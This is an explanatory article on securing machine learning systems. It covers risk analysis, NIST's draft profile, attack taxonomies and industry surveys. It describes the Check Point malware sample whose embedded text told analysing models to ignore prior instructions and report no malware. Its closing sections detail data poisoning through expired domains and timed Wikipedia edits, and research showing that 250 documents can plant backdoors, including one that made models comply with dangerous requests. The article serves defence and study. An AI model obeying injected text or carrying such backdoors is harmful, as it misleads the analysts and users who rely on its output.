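# Security of machine learning systems: the risk questions for engineers who build and field models

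## How does securing machine learning differ from using it for security?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Banks use it to judge loan applications, doctors to read scans, and office workers to draft and summarise text. Such software has the usual weaknesses of software and some of its own. People can tamper with the examples, craft an input that causes a wrong answer, or recover private records from the finished system. Machine learning security is the work of protecting learning systems, including their data, models, software and outputs. People often confuse it with using machine learning as a security tool, for instance to detect intruders on a network or find flaws in software.

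### One classifier and three security goals

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a bank wants one that separates loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default, and suppose it looks at only two numbers: how many payments the applicant has missed in the past two years, and the applicant's debts as a share of yearly income. It combines them into a score:

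score = (w₁ × missed payments) + (w₂ × debt share)

The bank scores each applicant as w₁ × missed payments + w₂ × debt-to-income ratio, and refuses anyone who scores above 1.5. Nobody at the bank chooses the weights, w₁ and w₂. They are set by training, in which a learning algorithm goes through the records of past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and gradually adjusts the weights until the score separates the two groups about as well as it can. Suppose training ends with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The formula with these weights is the model, and running it on a new applicant is inference. An applicant with two missed payments and debts at 40% of income scores 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so the bank refuses the loan.

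A smaller bank with only a few hundred past borrowers might not have enough records to train a model from scratch. It could start with the first bank's weights and train them further on its own records, which is called fine-tuning. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights where this model has two, but the terms mean the same thing. Companies often build products by fine-tuning a large general model (a foundation model) that someone else trained, and they inherit whatever the original training put into the weights.

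Security engineers usually work towards three goals. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it, integrity means nobody alters data or the system's behaviour without permission, and availability means the system works when people need it.

For the bank, confidentiality covers the old borrowers' records and the new applicants' details. It may also cover the weights, since a person who knows them can work out exactly which application will pass. Securing the database is not enough to keep the records confidential, because training builds some of the data into the model. A model with two weights retains hardly anything about a single borrower, but one with far more weights can retain far more.

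A model's integrity can fail when it scores an applicant or when it is trained. An applicant who scores 1.8 might hide half of his debts, which lowers his score to 1.4 and gets him the loan. Someone with access to the training records might instead relabel a batch of defaulters as good payers, so that the algorithm learns a lower weight for missed payments, say 0.2. The same applicant, who has two missed payments, then scores 1.2 without hiding anything, as does everyone else with the same record.

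Keeping a machine learning system available is largely the ordinary problem of keeping a server running. But McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, warn that an organisation that relies entirely on a learning system may be unable to recover when the system fails, even if it still has all the data. This is probably partly because running the same training process on a different graphics processor can give dramatically different results, as they note elsewhere in the report. If the bank retrained its model, it might get a somewhat different one.

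### Protecting models, defending with them, attacking with them

The discussion so far has been about protecting a machine learning system that a bank uses for lending. The same bank might also defend itself with a model, using it to look for stolen cards among its transactions. A third, separate activity is attacking with a model. A criminal might use a language model to write convincing letters in the bank's name, and those letters can do harm even if the bank uses no machine learning.

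In their 2020 report, McGraw and his co-authors at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning try to list the risks in a generic learning system before anyone builds it. They write for engineers who have to make sure that a learning system is itself secure, which they call "security of ML". They leave out "ML for security", which means using a learning system to implement a security feature.

McGraw and colleagues also complain, in one sentence, that some earlier literature blurred the two practices by treating both in the same work. They cite *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which Marco Barreno and colleagues published in 2006. The complaint is a little hard on that paper, from which McGraw and colleagues take the word "causative" for attacks on training data. The blurring is also understandable, because spam filters and intrusion detectors were among the first learning systems with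 determined opponents, so researchers studying attacks on learning naturally studied security tools.

The distinction still matters because the two kinds of work call for different evidence. A team that buys a detector wants to know how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. A team that protects a model wants to know who can alter its training data, who can query it, and what happens downstream when it is wrong. Answering one set of questions does not answer the other. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) applies the point to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models: "A model that performs well on security tasks is not necessarily a secure model." A language model might be very good at finding flaws in other people's code and still leak its training data to anyone who asks in the right way.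 A model that performs no security tasks, such as the bank's loan model, also needs protection.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted a three-way split that matches the one above almost exactly. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft guide for organisations that already run a security programme, divide the subject into three focus areas:

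| Focus area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Secure | AI systems themselves, their supply chains (including data and machine learning infrastructure), and the other systems and data they rely on |
| Defend | Use of AI in defence, such as sorting real threats from noise among thousands of alerts, and the difficulties that come with it |
| Thwart | Resilience against attackers who use AI, which makes attacks faster, larger in scale and easier to mount |

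The draft's Secure and Defend areas closely, but not perfectly, match the distinction between securing machine learning and using it for security. The draft deliberately leaves the term "AI" undefined and counts search engines and hand-written expert systems among its examples, so Secure covers more than machine learning. Defend includes the new risks that defensive models introduce, so a malware detector falls under both Defend and Secure. Megas and colleagues accept this overlap and write that each area enables the other two. Barbara Cuthill, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will ultimately have to deal with all three.

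The document is still a draft. NIST released it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In April, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reported more than 1,400 comments and described a next draft, then in preparation, that kept the three focus areas. NIST had planned to release that version, the initial public draft, during 2026, but in mid-November its project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", with no change in the technologies covered, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. NIST now describes the profile's domain as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity", which is close to the Berryville pair of phrases.

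In many places the draft states only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. NIST defends this by pointing out that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Some commenters objected that the phrase hides what is new about language models, such as attacks through prompts and the theft of weights. The loan model shows that both sides have a point. Encryption prevents a thief who copies the file of weights from reading them, but it doesn't protect the weights if the bank's website displays exact scores. An applicant with one missed payment and no debts scores 0.5, and an applicant with no missed payments and debts equal to a year's income scores 2, so anyone who makes those two enquiries learns both weights.

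### Six kinds of attack

That trick with the website is a small example of what McGraw and colleagues call model extraction. They sort attacks on learning systems into six types, according to whether the attacker manipulates the system's behaviour or extracts information from it, and whether the target is the training data, the inputs or the model.

- Data manipulation, or poisoning: the attacker changes the training data, and the model learns the wrong thing from it.
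- Input manipulation: the attacker crafts an input to a running model so that it gives a wrong output, as when researchers made a classifier take a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- Model manipulation: the attacker publishes a model with hidden behaviour and waits for others to adopt it.
- Data extraction: the attacker queries or inspects a model to learn about the records behind it, for instance whether a certain person's record was among them.
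- Input extraction: the attacker sees a model's outputs and works back to inputs that should have stayed secret, such as details of a patient's medical record from the recommended dose of a drug.
- Model extraction: the attacker copies the behaviour or the weights of a model whose insides the owner meant to hide.

A loan applicant who hides his debts is manipulating an input, and a person who relabels defaulters is manipulating training data. Input manipulation affects the output for that input, while data manipulation affects the outputs for later inputs, including those from people who have never heard of the attack. In a system that keeps learning while in use, a manipulated input can do both, because inputs become training data. Most classifiers, however, are trained once, and their developers then freeze the weights.

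McGraw and colleagues tie manipulation to integrity and extraction to confidentiality. None of their six attack types covers availability. They treat denial of service separately, as a risk to the whole system, so an engineer who used the six types as a complete checklist would miss it. They also distinguish attacks from risks, describing an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks. One attack may therefore depend on several weaknesses in the design, and removing any one of them may be enough to stop it.

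How much attention each type of attack receives is a poor guide to its importance. McGraw, Bonett and colleagues presented an earlier version of the list in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019). They found that input manipulation was by far the most common attack in the literature and knew of few examples of model manipulation, but they thought model manipulation deserved attention because developers so often release models for others to reuse. The six types predate the spread of language models that read documents and operate other software. They still apply to these models, but attackers now have many more ways to supply inputs.

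### When the security tool is the target

A malware detector is an example of machine learning used for security, but it is also a learning system whose weights, training data and inputs need protection. Its inputs are unusual because they come from its opponents. Everyone who writes malware wants the detector to fail, whereas most people who apply for a loan are not trying to break the bank's model.

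Cylance, a security company that BlackBerry had recently bought, sold an antivirus product built around such a model. In July 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass it. They studied how the product scored files and noticed that it strongly favoured those containing text from a particular video game. When they appended such text to known malicious programs, the programs still worked as before, but the product scored most of them as harmless. The researchers did not need access to Cylance's servers or training data. The product relied on a shortcut for recognising safe files, either learned by the model or built in by its makers, and an attacker could exploit it by giving malicious files the same features.

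The Cylance product is bought as a security tool, so it belongs under machine learning for security. The bypass is input manipulation, which machine learning security aims to prevent. McGraw and colleagues are not quite consistent about such attacks. They write that they will mostly ignore attacks that specifically circumvent defences based on machine learning, yet one of their examples of input manipulation is a spam message that a filter accepts as legitimate. It seems best to read the exclusion as only a limit on their subject, because input manipulation works the same way whether the model scores files, emails or borrowers.

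Detectors can also fail by raising so many alarms that people ignore them. McGraw and colleagues say this problem is worst in intrusion detection. An attacker who cannot hide his activity from the detector may try to trigger false alarms instead. The usual measure of a detector is its accuracy on a collection of past attacks. This doesn't cover evasion or deliberate false alarms well, because nobody assembled the collection with this particular detector in mind.

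Security teams have begun to give similar work to language models, which read suspicious code and explain what it does. In June 2025 Check Point Research described a malware sample containing plain English text that instructed any language model examining it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. This was an attempt at prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The attempt failed on the models Check Point tested, but it is evidence that attackers now target the models analysts use. The Cylance researchers had to study a product closely to learn what would change its result, whereas whoever wrote this sample could add a few sentences without knowing whether they would work.

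### Risks without an attacker

Much of the research literature is called "adversarial machine learning", and NIST uses that name for its catalogue of attacks and countermeasures. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the catalogue on 9 November, with a focus on agents, which are models that can take actions through other software. "Adversarial machine learning" suits a catalogue of attacks, but the whole field is better called "machine learning security" because the older name is too narrow for what McGraw wants engineers to examine.

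The 2020 report by McGraw and colleagues lists the ten most important risks, and several of them can do harm without an attacker. A model can overfit, which means it memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. A team may be unable to rebuild a system and get the same behaviour. Engineers may also leave metadata in their data, such as the camera details stored with a photograph, and the model may then sort by the metadata and ignore the picture. Elsewhere the report mentions a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow instead, although nobody had attacked it. McGraw and colleagues attribute such flaws to mistakes by well-meaning engineers, and include them because they think an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure.

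A sceptic could reply that this turns every defect into a security problem and leaves the word "security" with little meaning. NIST may take a more cautious approach in its guidance on handling incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. But MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may split the resulting guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for the rest. That makes sense after something has gone wrong, because different people may be responsible for chasing an intruder and repairing a faulty model.

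Separating accidental flaws from attacks makes less sense while a system is being designed, because the same weakness often causes accidental errors and makes attacks easier. An overfit model is unreliable even when nobody is attacking it, and it is also easier to fool, because an attacker can find an input it gets wrong by changing a training example only slightly. An attacker could also have easily fooled the snow detector with a picture of a husky against a white background.

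## Why ask about risk during design?

Software engineers distinguish coding bugs from design flaws. A coding bug is a mistake in the program text that a programmer can correct, often in one place. In July 2001, the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software because of an error in a single line (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). A design flaw is a mistake in what the engineers decided to build, and it remains even if every line of the program is correct. The bank's website has a design flaw because it displays exact loan scores, which lets an attacker work out both weights from two enquiries even though the code does what the engineers intended. To fix this, the bank has to reconsider what applicants should see. If it shows only "approved" or "refused", an attacker needs many more enquiries to find the dividing line, but honest applicants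 also learn less about why the bank turned them down.

Design decisions are easier to change before training than after. Suppose a bank trains a model on its borrowers' records, then learns that it had no right to use some of them. It can quickly delete those records from its database, but they have already influenced the model's weights. McGraw and colleagues note that the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without those records, which for large models is expensive and often infeasible.

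### The habit of penetrate and patch

In the 1990s, people mostly dealt with insecure software one bug at a time. Hackers broke into a program, newspapers covered the break-in, and the maker fixed the bug and waited for the next break-in. Security engineers called this "penetrate and patch". Few people asked why the software had so many bugs.

In January 2002, Microsoft stopped all new development for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known security bugs. The resulting practices became the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks at each stage of building software. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write that the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of the company's database software. Much else changed between those versions, so the new practices may not account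 for the whole drop.

McGraw and colleagues wrote their 2020 report because they saw machine learning repeating a cycle from the 1990s, in which a researcher publishes a striking attack, the press reports it, developers block that particular attack, and the cycle starts again. Six years later the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning still compared the field to software security in 1998. Most security people in 1998 talked about one kind of memory bug and about penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, just as most now talk about prompt injection and red teaming, which is much the same exercise on a model. In an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, McGraw said, "You cannot pen test your way to security." Testers try the attacks they know, and a system that withstands those may still be vulnerable to others.

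### Nine components

The institute's alternative is architectural risk analysis. An engineer draws the system's components, with arrows for the flow of information, and asks what could go wrong in each. The engineer then looks for risks that arise only when the components work together. The engineer also considers controls, but gives little attention to individual lines of code.

McGraw and colleagues had no particular system to analyse, so they drew a generic one with nine components. Four are processes (assembling the dataset, learning, evaluation and inference), and the other five are things, such as the data and the trained model. An engineer with a real system first matches its parts to these nine, as McGraw and colleagues do with an earlier version of Google Translate. The table shows how many risks they list for each component and gives one question drawn from each list.

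| Component | In Google Translate | Risks listed | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Text from Google's own collections, including Wikipedia articles and news sites | 13 | Could the system's own output be in there? |
| Dataset assembly | Software that pairs sentences in two languages and splits words into pieces | 8 | Does the conversion lose anything, such as accents? |
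| Datasets | Sentence pairs, divided into a training set and a test set | 7 | How much of the training data could an attacker control? |
| Learning algorithm | Neural networks that encode a sentence and produce its translation | 11 | Does the system keep learning while in use? |
| Evaluation | A standard score for the quality of translations | 7 | Do the test sentences resemble what users will enter? |
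| Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 | Who controls them? |
| Model | The trained network, with millions of weights | 5 | Could it reveal its training data? |
| Inference algorithm | The service that people know as Google Translate | 6 | Do users see how confident the model is? |
| Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 | Could someone alter them on the way to the reader? |

The first question in the table comes from a story about Google Translate. In the story, people put machine translations on their web pages, Google collected those pages as training data, and the translator began to train on its own mistakes. McGraw and colleagues call this a rumour in one place and a fact in another. Every part of such a system can work as intended, so a programmer who checks the parts one by one will find nothing to correct. An engineer who diagrams the data flow has a fair chance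 of noticing that the outputs feed back into the raw data.

The number of risks listed under a component is a poor guide to how much that component matters. The learning algorithm has the second-longest list, but McGraw and colleagues consider it a much smaller risk than the data engineers use to train, test and run the system.

The nine components are followed by ten risks to the system as a whole. One is overconfidence. People treat the model's output as certain and stop checking it, so an attack on the model may go unnoticed. Another is that an error in the output spreads through later decisions in ways nobody foresaw when testing the model alone.

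McGraw and colleagues count 78 risks. Their printed lists contain 79, of which 69 are component risks and 10 are system-wide, but two risks in the inference list are both numbered 3, and counting that number once gives 78. An engineer who cites a risk by number should therefore also give its name.

### Two kinds of risk and a top ten

Some of the 78 are risks of deliberate attack, and others are the engineers' own mistakes, which McGraw and colleagues call intrinsic design flaws. They count both kinds as equally valid and mix them in their top ten:

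1. Adversarial examples: someone alters an input, often very slightly, and the model gets it wrong.
2. Data poisoning: an attacker changes the training data.
3. Online system manipulation: an attacker slowly retrains a system that learns while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: a team fine-tunes a base model that an attacker has already compromised.
5. Data confidentiality: outsiders extract sensitive training data from the model.
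6. Data trustworthiness: the data come from unsuitable or unreliable sources.
7. Reproducibility: nobody can rebuild the system and get the same results.
8. Overfitting: the model memorises its training examples.
9. Encoding integrity: the way engineers convert or filter the data biases the model.
10. Output integrity: an attacker changes the output before it reaches whoever uses it.

Of the ten risks that McGraw and colleagues list, reproducibility, overfitting and encoding integrity are flaws that engineers introduce themselves. Problems with data trustworthiness can come from engineers or attackers, and the other six risks are mainly attacks. Adversarial examples come first on the list, even though McGraw and colleagues complain that these get so much attention that people forget the other risks.

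### When the vendor has already decided

In January 2024 the Berryville Institute (BIML) applied the method to large language models. It listed 81 risks and again picked out the ten most important. The main change from 2020 is in who can answer the questions. A bank that trains its own loan model controls all nine components, whereas a company that builds on someone else's foundation model does not. McGraw told Decipher, in its *Q&A*, that four of the nine had now gone into a "black box", a system whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not the inside. The vendor chose the training data, divided it up and decided when the model was good enough, and its customers accept the risks that came with those choices. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), 23 of the 81 risks, or 28%, are tied to the black box.

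The vendor may not know the answers either. McGraw told Farrow that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had cost about $63 million to build, nearly all of it for computing. He got the figure from informal sources. At that price, he said, developers cannot train two models just to learn which dataset is better.

McGraw and his co-authors put "recursive pollution" first among the 2024 risks. It is the Google Translate loop on a larger scale. Language models produce wrong text, people publish it, and developers collect it to train the next models. Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'* quotes McGraw's warning that there could soon be too much pollution to control. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the loop has not stopped progress so far, though it may have done less visible damage.

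A black-box model remains a black box after fine-tuning. McGraw told TechTarget that further training leaves the original risks in place and makes them harder to find, and that open models have these risks too. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but the download does not include a record of where the training data came from.

An application builder can still ask the vendor where the data came from, how the vendor cleaned it, and what fine-tuning followed. McGraw compares the answers to the list of ingredients on a can of food. He doubts that vendors will volunteer them, and the 2024 report includes a suggestion for regulators with each of the 23 risks. He also concedes to Farrow that a full list of ingredients would not explain how the model works.

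The builder can ask much more about the application around the model. Suppose the bank wants a language model to draft replies to customers' complaints. Its engineers can ask who writes the model's input, whether an employee reads each draft before it goes out, and what the bank will do when the same complaint gets two different replies, which McGraw says can happen even if the model hasn't changed. They can also ask whether the job needs a language model at all. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, suggests treating the model as something to protect, as a safeguard and as a possible attacker. Treating it as an attacker is useful for a builder who cannot see inside it. Engineers who assume that any draft may be hostile will not let a draft trigger a refund by itself, and they can decide this without knowing anything about the training data.

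When developers ask the University of Illinois security team to review a language model's code, the team typically starts by going through questions of this kind with the senior developers, according to the university's *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*. The code already exists by then, so the conversation happens later than the Berryville researchers would like.

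### What organisations do

The best-known evidence on how organisations secure machine learning in practice is now more than six years old. For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than a thousand employees. At each, they spoke to whoever built the models and whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Every organisation said the security of its AI systems mattered, but only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. (The figure in the paper's introduction, 25 out of 28, does not match its table.) One security analyst said the main threats were still deceptive emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

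The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (working back to private data) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The counts add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. Adversarial examples, first on the Berryville list published a month earlier, came last among the attacks that anyone chose. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that many people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon produced racist messages.

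No respondent chose the option "attacking the ML supply chain". Yet ten of the organisations rented machine learning from a cloud provider, and one interviewee said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that the popular free toolkits had already withstood such attacks. The sample leaned towards security-conscious fields such as finance and health care and left out start-ups, so the average company in 2020 was probably less prepared than those in the sample.

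Newer surveys offer less evidence. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a background in security tended to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, though the finding is plausible, and Kakkad and colleagues cite a larger study in which practitioners put functionality ahead of security. Researchers usually accept a link if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. There was very little difference between one of the security comparisons, which passed at 3.5%, and one of the machine learning comparisons, which failed at 5.6%.

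HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security managers and said that one in eight reported AI breaches now involves agents. HiddenLayer sells protection against such breaches, and builders can't work out how often breaches happen from a share of reported breaches. Neither survey shows whether organisations now have the tools that Microsoft's interviewees lacked.

### Real attackers and cheap methods

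*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have concentrated on attacks that criminals seldom need, which may support the analyst who worried more about deceptive emails. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. For the bank's loan model, it consists of the two weights. One fewer missed payment lowers the score by 0.5, and reducing debts by a tenth of yearly income lowers it by another 0.2. With a large model, attackers can use the gradient to find a tiny change to a picture that makes the model misread it. But a loan applicant can lower his score without calculating a gradient, by hiding half his debts.

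Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for web pages that imitate a trusted site. In July 2022 alone, the detector scored about 9,000 pages so close to the dividing line that experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small group of the rest and found tricks that had been in use for decades.

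This evidence has a gap, because a page would not be among the 9,000 if an attacker had used gradients well enough to get it clearly onto the safe side of the line. Apruzzese and colleagues end their conference slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on models that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks in practice, but it relies on the earlier paper for this, so it adds little new evidence.

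The system around a model can also make clever attacks harder. Facebook's spam detection, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop anyone who sends large numbers of trial messages, few messages reach the most sophisticated models, and verdicts are not immediate. A spammer has to get past every layer and cannot easily tell which one stopped him. This protection comes from the arrangement of the parts, which an architectural risk analysis examines.

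*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks on models. It finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wants. It also matches the cases to design changes that could have reduced the risk.

Most attackers care more about how much money and effort an attack takes than about how clever it is. Researchers rarely measure this well, and usually count queries, the number of times an attacker has to try the model. In a 2021 contest to slip past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, but the third-place team was the first to submit its solution and the winner was the last. Both teams relied only on their own expertise, so the query count left out the hours they spent thinking. Of the 88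 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Arguments based on what an attack costs can go out of date. If a language model can do an expert's work for a few dollars, attackers may take up methods that were too much trouble in 2022. For now, a team would do well to deal first with attacks that take little money or effort. A defence that stops only attackers who know little about the system is still worth having, because most attackers know little about it.

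### Long lists and missing attackers

The threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack welcomed the 2020 report as an important step, but in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog he found the long list hard to use. Some entries overlap, and he could not tell, for instance, which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". The list also mixes what an attacker might do, what might go wrong, and the consequences. He doubted that the report made clear when a team should use the list, or whether senior engineers were expected to sit through a series of meetings about all 78 risks. He called the report "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", but thought somebody could build it into a tool.

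McGraw and colleagues anticipated part of this. They call the list "dauntingly large", say they made it mostly to organise their own thinking, and expect readers to consult it while analysing a particular system. The list does get shorter in use. The bank's loan model has fixed weights and no sensors, so its engineers can cross out three entries about systems that keep learning and two about sensors. The overlaps are harder to excuse. Shostack asked McGraw and colleagues to tie the long list explicitly to the shorter ones, but he later added a correction, because the report already marks the top ten as drawn from the 78. He also suggested testing how well the report works for its different audiences, and guessed that specialists in machine learning security would get more from it than ordinary engineers. Such a test would be worth doing, because a list that only specialists can use will not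 help most of the teams Microsoft interviewed.

A second objection is that the lists give engineers little help in setting priorities. The top ten come without any estimate of likelihood or damage, so a team with money for two safeguards cannot tell from the ranking which two to buy. The reply is that likelihoods cannot be estimated for a generic system. Poisoning is a serious risk for a model that learns from public web pages and a small one for a model that learns from a bank's locked archive. This reply is fair, but it leaves engineers to rank the risks themselves.

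The lists also start from components, and most entries do not specify who the attacker is. Apruzzese and colleagues want engineers to state an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy for the whole system, since criminals want money or access and do not care about fooling a model as an end in itself. McGraw and colleagues do this only occasionally, as when they mention a loan applicant who has a reason to manipulate the inputs. This applicant is the obvious attacker for the bank to consider first. He wants a loan, knows his own finances, can lie on the form and cannot change the training records, so the bank should probably spend money first on checking declared debts. But engineers who thought only about him would never look for a batch of old records in which a clerk had mistakenly swapped "repaid" and "defaulted". The questions about datasets would lead them to check for such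 errors.

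## Who can influence the training data?

A clerk who accidentally swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" in a bank's loan records can spoil a model just as a fraudster can, but the fraudster chooses which records to swap. Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning. Only a few employees could change the bank's records, but anyone who can edit an encyclopedia article or comment on a news story can change the web pages that a large language model learns from.

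### One optimisation inside another

An attacker who poisons data never touches the model's weights. He chooses a set of examples, P, and the developer unknowingly mixes them with clean data. Training then finds the weights that fit the mixture best, and the attacker succeeds or fails according to how the finished model behaves:

weights(P) = the weights with the lowest average error on clean data + P

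attacker's choice = the P for which weights(P) best serves his goal

The second line contains the first, so the attacker has to predict how their examples will affect training, usually without knowing the clean data or the training method.

Suppose the bank uses a model with a single weight to predict what share of a loan it loses when a borrower defaults, so the prediction is the same for everybody. Training that minimises the mean squared error sets the weight to the average loss, say 40%. An attacker then adds false records of total loss until they make up 1% of the data. The average moves to 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 100 = 40.6, and the mean squared error on honest records rises by 0.6² = 0.36. If false records make up 2% of the data instead, the average moves to 41.2 and the error rises by 1.44, four times as much.

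Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the damage as C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C is a constant. In the bank's example, a = 2. They prove that the exponent is normally 2 whenever the error changes smoothly with the poisoned share and training has reached a clear minimum. But when they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible, because a training process that limits the influence of unusual examples keeps out some poison but also loses some useful data. They offer this as a hypothesis for real language models and prove it only for a much simpler model.

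Halder et al. measure general damage, meaning how much worse the model becomes on ordinary text. An attacker may instead want a targeted error, such as the approval of one particular loan, while everything else works normally. A third aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the poisoned examples the trigger always comes before the behaviour, so ordinary training strengthens the link between them. If the attacker picks a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data, few clean examples weaken that link. General damage is harder to achieve because every clean example counteracts it.

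### Expired domains and timed edits

Researchers long assumed that an attacker could get poisoned examples into a dataset, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was possible in practice. They looked at large image collections, which are often lists of web addresses with captions. Developers download the images themselves, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses.

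An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. That is about 40,000 images, far more than an attacker needs to cause a targeted error. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy and used it to train a model that matches images to descriptions. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time, and made a safety filter reject a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten collections, served no images from them, and counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

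Wikipedia volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders work from periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot reaches an article stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the live page. The snapshot schedule was predictable enough for Carlini and colleagues to estimate that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits to test this, and they acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep an attacker below these figures.

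The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. In one collection for which they had the original images, only one domain looked suspicious. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker needs to poison as a percentage of the training data. On that measure large models looked fairly safe, because they train on more text, and a fixed percentage of it soon becomes an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the required percentage stays fixed in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from general text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI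 company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of one). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is harmless and can be measured without further training. They measured it using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

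The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

An attacker could backdoor both the smallest and the largest model with 250 documents. If success had depended on their share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 5,400. A developer therefore can't count on diluting a backdoor with more clean text, and a larger collection also gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

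Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with backdoors planted during fine-tuning. One of the fine-tuning backdoors made the model comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples remained the most important factor even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data to do this, and developers usually guard that data better than text from the web.

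Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages can make a finished chatbot dangerous. After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives this later training. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. They also did not determine whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

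### From gibberish to harmful actions

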